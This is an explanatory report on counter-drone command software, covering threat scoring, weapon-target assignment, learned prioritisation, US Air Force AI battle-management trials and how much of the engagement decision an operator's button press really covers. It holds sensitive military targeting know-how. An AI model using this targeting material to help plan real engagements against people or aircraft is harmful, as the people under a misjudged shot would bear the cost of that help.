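# Operator Approval of Recommended Weapons in Counter-Drone Command Software

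## Counter-drone defence and the person at the console

Counter-drone defence means using sensors to find small unmanned aircraft, working out which of them are dangerous, and stopping those. An *effector* is any means of stopping a drone, such as a jammer, a gun, an interceptor drone, a missile or a laser. *Command software* combines the sensor data into one picture, ranks the threats, recommends an effector against each and passes on the order to use it. A human operator approves or refuses the recommendation, and may have only seconds to do so.

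Armed forces were slow to prepare for small drones. Their air defences were built for manned aircraft, and are unreliable and far too expensive to use against a hobby quadcopter, though a Patriot missile did bring one down in 2017. Dominicus chaired a NATO research group on counter-drone systems and described its work in a 2021 paper, *New Generation of Counter UAS Systems*. He wrote that an earlier NATO effort, from 2011 to 2016, failed to interest enough member countries. Fighting in eastern Ukraine, Iraq and Syria changed their minds, and the new group's first meeting, in Paris in June 2017, drew more people than its rooms could hold.

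In the United States, the coordinating body is Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF-401), which the Pentagon set up in August 2025 under Army leadership. Its remit extends well beyond the battlefield. At the task force's August 2026 summit, an FBI official said that soldiers in the Middle East and police in New Jersey sometimes face the same drone models, which anyone can buy online (Vincent, 2026, *One year in, America's counter-drone task force*).

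### Following one drone

Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems* reports that JIATF-401's handbook for beginners gives the speed of small drones as 20 to 45 miles an hour. At the top of that range, a quadcopter flying towards an air base covers a kilometre in about 50 seconds. Task & Purpose's *Military publishes handbook on how to identify, react to, and hide from* (2026) reports that the task force's shorter field guide divides the defence into four steps: detect, track and identify, defeat, and report. Dividing it into seven steps makes it easier to see where software has taken over.

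*Detection* comes first. A passive radio receiver can pick up the link between the quadcopter and its pilot, and may locate the pilot too, but it finds nothing if the drone flies itself. Radar can detect a radio-silent drone but can confuse it with birds, which return similar echoes and fly at similar speeds. Microphones work within a few hundred metres, and cameras are better at following a contact than at finding one. Dominicus described a design in which the radar runs at high sensitivity to miss little, and a camera or laser scanner then examines each contact. The high sensitivity produces false alarms by design, and a person or a program has to clear them.

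*Tracking* combines successive detections into a *track*, the software's running record of one object in the air, including its position, speed and estimated type. If radar and camera both detect the quadcopter, the software should merge their reports into one track. If it doesn't, the operator sees two drones. *Classification* then determines what kind of object is being tracked. An advanced radar can distinguish a quadcopter from a fixed-wing aircraft or a bird by counting propellers and blades.

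In air defence, *identification* means deciding between friend and foe, whereas Dominicus used the word for naming the exact model. Larger aircraft can identify themselves by transponder. Schmidt and Welsch (2021) pointed out in *Command and Control*, a chapter from NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, that the rules require only some aircraft to carry transponders, and that many small drones never appear on the regional air picture. The airframe does not reveal a drone's purpose either, since the same model can film a runway or drop a grenade on it. In December 2023, unidentified drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on and off for 17 days, and the Air Force moved its F-22 fighters away before anyone could establish what the drones were, who was flying them or why.

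The *decision* includes options other than shooting. Dominicus's group listed fifteen possible effects on a drone, from ignoring it to destroying it. If the quadcopter is racing at the base with a visible explosive, destroying it is the obvious choice. If it is loitering with a camera, shooting it down may only prompt the pilot to launch another, and following it home could be more useful. As an example, Brigadier General Matthew Ross, the director of JIATF-401, told CTC Sentinel, a West Point counter-terrorism journal, in June 2026 that guards at a military installation had just located a ground control station and caught the person using it.

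*Engagement* is the use of the effector. *Assessment* follows, to determine whether the drone came down, whether there are more, and what investigators can learn from the wreck. Dominicus wanted each system to log everything it observed so that analysts could reconstruct the incident.

When Dominicus wrote, software did little in this chain. One person watched the radar and handed contacts to a second person who worked the camera. Most systems gave operators little more than a two-dimensional map, sometimes with a sound to announce a new contact. Dominicus argued that the next generation should hand contacts from radar to camera automatically, keep a prioritised list of threats up to date, and advise which effector to use on which target, given the rules of engagement and the risk to bystanders. This report calls such advice a *recommendation*, meaning the software's proposal to use a particular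 effector on a particular track.

By 2026, makers of command software said they had delivered much of this. Defense Advancement's *New Fire Control Framework Supports Evolving Counter-UAS Demands*, which relies largely on company claims, says that IBCS-M, a US Army counter-drone command system, fuses sensor data and automates fire control so that one operator can handle several threats at once. Some weapons are also partly automated. Ross said that the Bumblebee, a small interceptor drone, uses automatic target recognition for its final attack.

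JIATF-401's handbook is more reserved about artificial intelligence, which it treats as a way to sort, correlate and flag sensor data while people choose what to engage. Recommendations fit awkwardly into that division, because software that puts one track at the top of a list and names a gun beside it does much more than flag an anomaly, even if a person still has to agree.

### Ways to stop it

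Practitioners divide effectors into *soft kill*, which stops a drone electronically by jamming its signals or taking over its controls, and *hard kill*, which physically destroys or damages it. American officers often use "non-kinetic" and "kinetic" for roughly the same division. The four main kinds of effector differ in ways that affect the consequences of a wrong approval.

| Effector | How it works | How soon it takes effect | What limits its supply | What kinds of drone defeat it |
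|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jammer (soft kill) | Drowns the control link or satellite navigation in radio noise | The signal goes at once; the drone may then hover, land or fly home, depending on its settings | Needs only power, but has limited range and may disrupt friendly and civilian radio | Drones that fly themselves, trail a fibre-optic cable or switch frequency |
| Gun (hard kill) | Fires bullets or shells; the better rounds burst into pellets near the target | After the round's flight, which can last several seconds at longer range | Ammunition, and the short reach of each gun | Drones that manoeuvre while the round is in the air |
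| Interceptor (hard kill) | A small drone or missile flies out and hits the target or explodes near it | After the flight to the target | The number ready to launch; missiles often cost far more than the drone | Cheap drones in numbers large enough to exhaust the stock |
| Laser (hard kill) | Heats one spot on the drone until something vital fails | Light arrives instantly, but the beam must stay on the spot | Electric power and the few lasers in service; each shot is cheap | Drones arriving together, or under cover of bad weather |

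Jamming dominated the early counter-drone market. Dominicus cited a survey, last updated at the end of 2019, that counted 537 products from 277 manufacturers. More than three quarters of the products that could intervene against a drone used jamming or spoofing (feeding the drone false signals). Ross told CTC Sentinel that defenders in the United States had long used only soft-kill methods such as jamming, which work well against commercial drones but less well against modified ones. JIATF-401 is therefore adding interceptors and testing lasers and high-powered microwaves. The microwaves damage electronics and can hit several drones in one burst.

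This changes what the operator is responsible for. Jamming a harmless drone by mistake may also disrupt satellite navigation for people nearby. Firing a gun at one is more dangerous, because the rounds pass over anyone below and cannot be recalled. Dominicus thought that full automation might be acceptable where an effector carried little risk to people, but that firm rules and human judgement were necessary where the risk was greater. As hard-kill weapons spread to bases inside the United States, more of the software's recommendations will carry that greater risk.

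### Who is at the console

"The operator" can be several people, and the one who accepts a recommendation on the screen may be nowhere near the weapon. In the first-generation systems that Dominicus described, the radar and camera operators might make the decision together or refer it to a higher headquarters, and often another person worked the effector. The US Army divides its air-defence specialties in a similar way. According to the US Air Force, 14G soldiers run the radar and the command system, while 14S soldiers engage the target with weapons such as the short-range Avenger. The Pennsylvania National Guard says that 14G soldiers monitor the airspace, identify possible threats and coordinate the engagement.

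Many operators are not air-defence soldiers. Ross noted that Air Force security troops guard some American bases, military police patrol others, and contractors protect some shipyards. Countering drones is one of several duties for these people.

Even a specialist has plenty to do besides judging recommendations. Small Wars Journal's *C-UAS Operations* (2026) opens with an operator looking back and forth between windows, one for each sensor or layer of data, on one of several monitors. The scene may be an illustration rather than a report of a real shift, but it matches a common complaint in the industry. In Shephard's *Creating a decision advantage*, Brian Shand of the manufacturer L3Harris, which has a product to sell, argued that suppliers must reduce operators' workload and turn fragmented sensor data into decisions. Ross raised the same problem from the field, saying that patrol leaders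 on the Mexican border would ask for a mobile device showing what the operations centre can see before they asked for a new interceptor.

The operator may not hold the authority to engage. Schmidt and Welsch wrote that, as a general rule, NATO commanders must delegate a decision further down, towards the person who shoots, the less time it allows. They wanted planners to settle the points of delegation beforehand, and noted that force requires a hostile act or hostile intent, which is hard to establish where friendly and neutral drones are also flying. At bases in the United States, the commander holds the authority. According to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet on a memorandum of December 2025, the department left out "overly prescriptive engagement criteria" to give commanders room, and told them to write procedures for their own installations within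 60 days. Operators using the same software at different bases may therefore work to different standards.

Colonel Marc Pelini of the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that department policy required a human somewhere in the decision cycle to authorise the engagement (ASDNews, *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI*, 2021). He added that swarms had already prompted discussion of changing this.

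### What the operator sees and presses

In March 2026 JIATF-401 chose the same software, Lattice, as the common tactical system for counter-drone work, which is bringing it to many American consoles. Lattice is a command platform from the defence company Anduril. Scher (2026), in *Joint Interagency Task Force spearheads contract, unifies drone defenses*, announced the choice for the task force and valued the purchasing agreement behind it at $20 billion. The counter-drone order was the first under that agreement and is worth $87 million, according to COTS Journal's *IATF-401 Selects Lattice as Enterprise Tactical Command and Control Platform for C-UAS*, which reprints Anduril's own account. The U.S. Army says the agreement replaces more than 120 separate procurement actions for Anduril's products.

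Six months later, in September 2026, US Northern Command held Falcon Peak 26.2 at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The exercise tested interceptor drones, shotgun-based weapons and sensors in conditions like those of the Mexican border. Vincent (2026), in *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise*, reported that companies had to feed their sensor data, radar tracks and targeting data directly into Lattice to take part. At least 20 companies did, with between 15 and 30 chances to attempt an intercept. The requirement is attractive because a base could then buy any sensor or weapon and plug it in. It also means that one company's choices about how its software shows recommendations and how operators accept them will shape operators' habits across the force.

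*Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum of 28 September in which the defence secretary told officials to treat delay in handling counter-drone requests as an operational risk. He was referring to delays in paperwork, such as radio-frequency permits and safety reviews, not in the operator's approval of a shot.

Dominicus cited Falcon Shield, from the European company Leonardo, as an example of an advanced first-generation system. It combines radar, radio receivers, cameras with a laser rangefinder, and a jammer. Because the jammer is its only effector, there is little to recommend beyond whether to use it. In China, *Strategic Enhancement of C-UAS* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a model in which people and computers share command decisions against drones. The model is a design on paper, from two universities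 and an electronics institute.

Little public information exists about the moment of approval, and what there is comes from sellers. *Human Factors in Counter-UAV Operations*, from D-Fend Solutions, an Israeli maker of systems that take over a drone's controls, promotes smart alerts, built-in threat classification and "one-click mitigation options", which are supposed to let an operator assess a drone's intent and respond within seconds. If that is accurate, the system's inferences about what the object is and its intent reach the operator as a label and a button. Neither Scher's announcement of Lattice nor Vincent's account from Yuma describes what operators see when a recommendation appears or what they must press to accept it.

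The published test results do not show whether an operator's approval depends on the recommendation being right. In an earlier seven-day trial at Yuma, according to Defense Advancement, Lattice integrated a sensor and an effector new to it within hours and then scored four kills in four live-fire intercepts. This is good evidence that the equipment connects and the weapon hits, but it gives no evidence about the operator, because someone who reads every recommendation closely and someone who approves everything would both score four out of four when all the targets are real. Their results would differ only when the software is wrong, for example when the track is a friendly drone or a bird, or when the proposed gun would fire towards a crowded road.

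## How the software ranks threats and recommends an effector

Command software produces a recommendation in two steps. *Threat evaluation* scores each track by how dangerous and how urgent it is. *Weapon-target assignment* then matches effectors to tracks to minimize expected damage. The second step does not check the scores from the first, so if the software has scored a harmless drone as dangerous, it will still assign an effector to that drone even when the second step works correctly.

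### Scoring the tracks

Most of the inputs come from the track: position, speed, heading, height and estimated type. The software uses them to estimate how soon the object could reach a defended asset. If the object is not flying straight at the asset, air-defence software often computes its closest point of approach, which is the nearest it will come if it holds its course and speed. Small drones, however, often change course and speed. A drone hovering 600 metres away has no estimated arrival time, so it falls to the bottom of a list sorted by arrival time, although it could turn towards the asset and reach it within half a minute.

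The simplest scoring methods are written rules. Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, lists three common ones: taking the closest drone first, favouring drones heading for the most valuable zones, and combining the distance to impact with the value of the threatened zone. *DroneShield-AI* (2026), a proposed detection system, uses a weighted sum of three sensor scores and a context score, with weights of 0.35, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.10. For a total between 0.25 and 0.45, the software notifies the duty officer, and for one between 0.45 and 0.65, it recommends jamming. If an object's total is 0.44 and its third sensor score rises by 0.1, the total becomes 0.47 and the software recommends jamming. Because context carries only a tenth of the weight, strong sensor scores can raise the total above 0.45 whatever the context.

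Bayesian scoring estimates the probability of something nobody can observe directly, such as hostile intent. A Bayesian network links it to things the sensors can observe and updates the probability as observations arrive. Johansson and Falkman (2008), in *A Bayesian network approach to threat evaluation*, built one for air defence, which allowed their system to handle imperfect observations. In an invented example, 10 of every 80 unidentified objects near a base are hostile. Six of those 10 fly straight at the fuel store, and so do 14 of the 70 harmless ones. Six of the 20 objects on that path are therefore hostile, a probability of 30%. If one object in five were hostile to begin with, instead of one in eight, the same flight path would give 43%. Somebody has to supply that starting figure, and a base that has never been attacked has little evidence for estimating it.

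A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. An Australian defence report, *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, tried a related method, an evidential network, for ranking threats to ships. Such a network can represent ignorance as well as uncertainty, so an object nobody has examined need not get the same score as one with evenly balanced evidence.

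Learned scoring replaces the written rule with a model fitted to examples. In Zhao and colleagues' system, a neural network estimates each track's type and threat level from its movements over time. Language models can also score threats, with mixed results. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), a study of defending drones commanded by language models, a cheap model labeled a civilian camera drone "the primary threat" and cited a predicted breach time of 17.5 seconds. A stronger model identified the same contact as a camera drone and advised against assigning a defender to it. A few such cases can't establish an error rate, but they show that a score can correctly reflect how urgent a contact is and still misjudge how dangerous it is.

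It is hard to establish which method works best. The thesis *Evaluating the Performance of TEWA Systems* noted that many threat evaluation and weapon allocation (TEWA) systems were already in use, although it was unclear how to evaluate them. One reason is that shooting down a drone prevents anyone from seeing what it would have done.

### Matching effectors to drones

Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, start from the standard objective, which is to choose the assignments that minimise the total expected damage:

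$$\min_{x}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i \prod_{j=1}^{M} (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

Here *N* is the number of drones and *M* is the number of effectors. *V*ᵢ is the damage drone *i* does if it gets through, and *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that effector *j* stops drone *i*. The decision variable *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the software assigns effector *j* to drone *i* and 0 otherwise. Any number to the power 0 is 1, so effectors not assigned to a drone don't change its product. The product is therefore the probability that the drone survives every effector assigned to it.

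If a gun stops a drone half the time and an interceptor stops it 80% of the time, the drone has a 10% chance (0.5 × 0.2) of surviving both. This assumes that the two fail independently, which is doubtful if both aim from the same inaccurate track.

The number of possible plans grows very fast. Twenty effectors, each free to engage any of 20 drones, allow about 10²⁶ plans. The software cannot consider each effector separately, because the value of a second shot at a drone depends on the first. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. For a long time, designers therefore settled for good plans that a computer could find in time. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* reported exact solutions for up to 80 weapons and 80 targets, and almost optimal ones for 200 of each within a few seconds.

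The number of weapons and targets is no longer much of an obstacle to computing assignments for a single round of firing. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, rewrote the problem as a choice among groups of weapons for each target, and had the computer generate only the groups that could improve the plan. Pytlak and colleagues used this approach on an ordinary desktop processor and needed about half a second for 400 weapons against 400 targets, and about three minutes for 10,000 against 10,000. The calculation would take a few thousandths of a second for a base with a dozen effectors.

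Approximation is still necessary when the defender can fire in several rounds. A defender who can see what has survived and fire again should hold some weapons back, and the exact solution has to plan for every combination of survivors. With 50 drones there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. Pytlak and colleagues avoid this by planning from the current situation, carrying out only the first round, and then planning again from what is left. In their simulation of 400 weapons against 400 targets, three rounds of this roughly halved the value of the surviving targets compared with firing everything at once. With 20 weapons against 80 targets, it made almost no difference. The simulation added no new targets after the first round and always recorded correctly which ones had been destroyed. Repeated planning also means that the recommendation may change while the operator is still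 reading the last one.

*Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) notes that research on swarm defence also commonly assumes perfect sensing. Ordinary assignment does not account for the attacker's reactions either. Allen (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense*, simulated intruders that could dodge and found that planning for their reactions raised the estimated chance of a successful defence from 94.6% to 96.8%.

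The standard version requires every weapon to engage a target. Pytlak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody does this in practice, and suggest adding the cost of using a weapon to the objective. Besides saving ammunition, the other reason to hold fire is that the target may be harmless, but the standard objective has no term for that possibility.

### Three drones and three effectors

Suppose three objects approach a base that has one jammer, one gun and one interceptor, and local rules allow at most one effector per drone. Drones A and B are hostile, with values of 10 and 6. Object C is unidentified and has a 30% chance of being a hostile drone with a value of 10, so its expected value is 3. Each cell below gives the chance of success, then the expected value saved.

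| Effector | A (value 10) | B (value 6) | C (expected value 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jammer | 0.1; saves 1.0 | 0.8; saves 4.8 | 0.5; saves 1.5 |
| Gun | 0.5; saves 5.0 | 0.6; saves 3.6 | 0.6; saves 1.8 |
| Interceptor | 0.8; saves 8.0 | 0.7; saves 4.2 | 0.7; saves 2.1 |

Minimising expected damage is the same as maximising the expected value saved. The best plan is to send the interceptor at A, jam B and fire the gun at C, which saves 8.0 + 4.8 + 1.8 = 14.6 of the 19 at stake. C is probably harmless, but the objective has no penalty for hitting a harmless object, so firing at C can only improve the total.

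We now add a penalty of 5 for destroying a harmless object and 1 for jamming one, applied only when the effector works. Firing the gun at C still saves 1.8 on average, but the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.7 × 5 = 2.1, a net loss of 0.3. Jamming C has an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35, which leaves a net gain of 1.15.

| Plan | Value without the charges | Value with the charges |
|---|---|---|
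| Interceptor on A, jammer on B, gun on C | 14.6 | 12.5 |
| Interceptor on A, jammer on B, C left alone | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| Interceptor on A, gun on B, jammer on C | 13.1 | 12.75 |

The best plan is now to leave C alone. Only the penalty for a mistake has changed. With a penalty of 4 instead of 5, the software would assign the gun to C again, for a total of 12.92. The choice between 4 and 5 is a value judgment that no sensor can settle. Somebody made it when writing or configuring the software, and an operator who approves the plan adopts it, perhaps without knowing that it exists. The limit of one effector per drone is another such choice. Without it, the software would also assign the idle gun to A, for a total of 13.8.

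The margin between the top two plans matters just as much. Leaving C alone beats jamming it by 0.05, or less than half a per cent, and the inputs are much less precise than that. If the chance that C is hostile were 31% instead of 30%, the best plan would be to jam it, and at 38% it would be to shoot it. The earlier change in the starting figure, from one hostile object in eight to one in five, raised the probability from 30% to 43%, enough to change the best plan from leaving C alone to shooting it. If the screen shows only the top plan, the operator cannot tell that another plan scored almost the same.

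### Priorities learned in simulation

A designer can let software learn priorities by trial and error instead of solving an explicit formula. In this method, called reinforcement learning, a program acts in a simulation and gradually adjusts its choices in response to rewards or penalties. Palmas simulated 50 drones attacking three zones, valued at 2, 5 and 10 and guarded by four effectors. The sensors recognised a drone with a medium explosive charge as medium only 40% of the time. Each effector had to turn towards its target and recharge for half a second after firing. Whenever a drone hit a zone, the program received a penalty equal to the drone's explosive power times the zone's value. Training ran for 80 million steps.

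Palmas compared the learned policy with random targeting and with a hand-written rule that weighed each drone's explosive power, its distance from the zones and the zones' values. Over 500 simulated attacks, average damage was 52.1% under the rule and 40.7% under the learned policy, a reduction of about 22%. Random targeting did worst. The learned policy also kept effectors on target 66.8% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the rule.

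The hand-written rule's score has no term for a drone's speed or heading, or for the direction each effector is pointing. The learned policy received the effectors' angles and several past positions of every drone, from which it could infer motion. Some of the policy's advantage may come from this extra information. A better rule, or an assignment solver of the kind described above, would have been a harder test.

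Palmas presents the program as decision support, which would give operators scores or ranked lists to approve or modify. The experiment included no operators, and it is hard to see when they would have time to review a recommendation. The fastest drones flew at 30 metres a second and started about 100 metres from the effectors, a distance they could cover in little more than three seconds. Every drone in the simulation was hostile, and the program had to pick a target for every effector at each decision, so it could not have learned to hold fire. Palmas leaves decoys to future work.

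Zhao and colleagues field-tested a command system in which a reinforcement-learning model proposes plans, a second model assesses them, and a commander selects one. The system then assigns tasks using a formula that minimises total cost. It intercepted all 17 drones in three exercises, during which at least one plan had to change. Operators' feedback and the subsequent results go back into the recommendation algorithm. This could improve the algorithm, but if commanders approve whatever it recommends, their feedback will mostly confirm its existing recommendations.

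### Speed and errors in the Air Force's experiments

The US Air Force has tested machine recommendations with human crews, on problems that unfold more slowly than a drone attack. Its experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), bring software developers together with battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during an air battle. The second sprint, in July 2025, covered "match effectors", the task of choosing the best available weapon against an identified target. The scenario was an attack on enemy forces.

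According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds, generated 30 times as many options as human teams, and was about as accurate as they were. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports that crews received a ranked list of effectors, often with reasons for the ranking. One participant said the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

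In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said that the software had produced ten plans in roughly eight seconds, while people had produced three in about 16 minutes, but that not all of the software's plans were viable. The faults were subtle ones. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example that the software might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. A single correction to one company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%.

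Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or one every 0.6 seconds. If 70% of 6,000 solutions are valid, 1,800 are invalid. No crew can check 6,000 solutions, so people judge the few at the top of the list. The Air Force has published validity figures for the solutions in general, but not for the top-ranked one, which an operator is most likely to accept.

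Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reported that in the third sprint, in September 2025, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the standard. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, qualified the result in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). He said the organisers had deliberately set problems outside the crews' normal training, and the company behind the best tool had cleaned and standardised all the briefing data beforehand. He also said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

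The 97% is a limited guide to drone defence for two further reasons. The briefing included spreadsheets with each weapon's probability of success, so the tools started with an agreed set of *p*ᵢⱼ values. A base facing an unfamiliar drone would lack these values. Henley also noted that the simulation did not fully include weather and that people added its effects by hand. The sprint was therefore a weak test of whether developers had fixed the fault that Claude described in the second sprint's tools.

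In May 2026 the Air Force joined three kinds of tool into one workflow. The first identified objects, the second matched effectors to them and the third generated plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes a battle manager whose team completed five or six taskings in the time it had needed for one, though analysis of the data was still under way. Errors can build up in such a chain. If each of three tools were right 90% of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time. A later sprint included real-time changes to the rules of engagement, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no error rates for it.

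### How a recommendation goes wrong

A recommendation can be wrong for several reasons, and an operator can catch the error only if the console shows some sign of it.

| What is wrong | Example | What could reveal it at the console | When nobody there could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified track | The software labels a bird as an attack drone | The camera shows a bird | The object is beyond the camera's range |
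| Stale data | The drone has turned since the last detection | An old time stamp, or an empty camera picture | The display shows a predicted position as if it were current |
| Wrong success estimate | The jammer has a high rating against a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable | The radio receiver finds no control link | The rating comes from tests on other drones or in better weather |
| Missing fact | A friendly drone is not on the air picture | The operator has heard about the flight by radio | Nobody has told the base about it |
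| Deception | Cheap decoys draw off the interceptors | The decoys behave differently from the armed drones | Decoys and armed drones look alike to every sensor |

A wrong success estimate can make a plan much worse without making it look odd. Suppose drone B in the worked example trails a fibre-optic cable, so the jammer has no chance against it. The recommended plan is then worth 8 instead of 12.8, while putting the gun on B and the jammer on C would still be worth 12.75. An operator who noticed that B had no radio link could save most of the lost value by refusing the recommendation and choosing that assignment instead.

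Classification errors change a drone's threat score. In the hand-written rule that Palmas used, the software divides a drone's weighted distance by an explosive rating of 1, 2 or 3. Rating a high-explosive drone as low therefore lowers its priority as much as tripling its distance would. The operator sees a dangerous drone near the bottom of the list, and the ranking doesn't show why.

The design of the software partly determines which errors people can see. If the radar classifies an object as a drone and the camera classifies it as a bird, the disagreement is a warning of a possible error. Software that merges both reports into one track and displays only the label it selects hides that warning, even if its labels are right more often than either sensor's.

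Operators cannot correct some errors, whatever the screen displays. Janssens and Middeldorp (2026), in *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, illustrate this with two hypothetical cases. In the first, a company wins a contract with a detector that performs well in tests but was trained only on fixed-wing drones, so it misses the rotary-wing drones that attackers use. In the second, a radar meets a contractual accuracy requirement of 85% only because its maker used fair-weather data and an employee adjusted the figure. During a hailstorm, the radar triggers too early, and the commander fires too soon and cannot reload for a second attempt.

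Janssens and Middeldorp argue that a commander cannot review such software's output in real time and so must be able to trust it blindly. That is too strong as a general rule, because a person can sometimes see on camera that the "drone" is a bird. But it holds in their two cases, where only the maker's test records showed the error. They propose that developers register their research designs in advance, including later updates, so that buyers can check which drones and which weather an accuracy figure covers.

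## What an operator approves

An operator usually accepts a recommendation with one action, such as pressing a button. Suppose the screen shows a track labeled "hostile quadcopter" and a recommendation to use a gun against it. An operator who presses "approve" agrees to four judgments at once.

| Judgment | What the operator agrees to | Example of an error | Where the operator might find it |
|---|---|---|---|
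| Hostility | The object is a hostile drone | It is a bird, or a police drone | Camera picture, flight schedules, a call to the neighbouring unit |
| Need | Somebody should stop it, not ignore it or follow it | Following it would have led guards to the pilot | Local rules, the commander's orders |
| Effector | The gun is the right means | The rounds would pass over a busy road | A map with lines of fire, a list of alternatives |
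| Timing | Now is the right moment | The drone is above a fuel store, and in four seconds will be above grass | The drone's predicted path |

People can easily confuse whether a drone is hostile with whether it needs to be brought down. For example, someone may have to bring down a hobbyist's drone that drifts into a runway's approach path, even though it is not hostile.

During threat evaluation, the software determines whether a track is hostile. It decides whether engaging the track is necessary based partly on any penalty for hitting something harmless, selects the effector based largely on the success probabilities, and sets the timing through the way it plans later rounds of fire. The operator sees only the resulting pairing of a track with a weapon.

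An operator can therefore think hard about one judgment and accept the other three from the software. An operator who studies the camera picture for eight seconds and sees that the quadcopter is carrying a grenade has checked carefully whether it is hostile. If they then press the button without looking at where the gun will fire, the software has still chosen the effector. The approval would look careful in the log because it came after eight seconds.

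An approval is *deliberate* if the operator would probably have withheld it had the available evidence shown the recommendation to be wrong. In this example, the approval is deliberate about hostility, because the operator would have refused if the camera had shown a bird. It is not deliberate about the effector, because the operator never looked at the map and so would have approved even if it had shown traffic behind the drone.

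Operators often have good reason to accept the software's judgment. They rarely have a better estimate than the software of a jammer's chances against a familiar drone model, and the commander may have decided hours earlier that any hostile drone inside the fence should come down. Problems arise when each party assumes that another has made the judgment. For example, a developer may treat the label "hostile" as provisional because someone will check it, but the operator may think it is settled because it is on the screen.

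Refusals can be just as ambiguous. If an operator refuses the gun because the track looks like a friendly drone, and the console records only a "no", the software may solve the assignment problem again and recommend the jammer against the same track, so the operator has to refuse a second time. Anyone who later uses the log to improve the software will not know whether the operator objected to the classification or the weapon.

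### Consent, veto and batch approval

Under *approval by consent*, the system fires only if the operator says yes. Under *approval by veto*, it fires after a set time unless the operator says no. An operator who reads the screen and decides in time gets the same result from both. If the operator is distracted, unsure or too slow, the drone may get through under consent, while under veto the effector fires and the software has made all four judgments alone.

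Consent and veto systems also leave different evidence. In a consent system, the button press proves that somebody acted, but experiments are needed to show whether operators check the recommendation before approving it. When a veto system fires, the log looks the same whether the operator agreed or was looking at another monitor. The right arrangement for each effector depends heavily on the consequences of a mistaken shot.

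*Batch approval* lets an operator approve several pairings with one press. If the software recommends effectors against five drones, the operator adopts 20 judgments at once. If each pairing has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the batch has about a 23% chance of containing at least one wrong pairing. Refusing the whole batch over one doubtful pairing would leave the other four drones unopposed, so the operator has a strong reason to approve the doubtful one too.

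Letting the operator reject a single pairing helps, but the software chose the pairings together, so rejecting one can change what the others should be. In the earlier example with three drones, rejecting the shot at C, the unidentified object, frees the gun. The gun should then fire at A if local rules allow two effectors on one drone. The software has to recalculate, and the operator has to read a new plan.

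A commander can also *approve a plan in advance*, for example by authorising interceptors against any hostile fixed-wing drone that crosses a certain line before dawn. The commander has thus decided that force is needed and which effector to use before any track appears. As each track appears, the software determines whether it is hostile and when to engage it.

### Levels of automation

Engineers describe such arrangements with scales of automation. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known one, a ten-level scale, in a 1978 study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. As Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens worded it in 2000, the computer offers no help at level 1, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. Command software mostly falls between levels 3 and 7.

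| Level | What the computer does | Counter-drone equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | A short ranked list of effectors, as in the Air Force's experiments |
| 4 | Suggests one option | A recommendation that the operator passes to a gun crew by radio |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval by consent |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Approval by veto |
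| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | A jammer that switches itself on and reports afterwards |

In the 1978 version of level 6, the computer informed the person in plenty of time to stop the action. In the 2000 version, the time is "restricted". The difference matters against a fast drone, because if the operator has no time to veto the action, the system is in practice at level 7.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also argued that a single number was not enough to describe a system's automation. They separated four stages, acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which designers can automate to a different degree. A console that waits for consent is at level 5 for choosing an action, but it may be far higher for analysing information if it merges the radar and camera reports and shows only "hostile quadcopter". Judging whether a drone is hostile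 is mostly analysis, so the software may have done it almost alone, even if the console's makers can truthfully say that it requires human approval.

Batch approval also counts as level 5, whether the operator approves one pairing or 50 with a single press. Approval in advance doesn't fit the scale well, because the operator has agreed, as at level 5, but when a drone appears the system acts as it would at level 7 or above.

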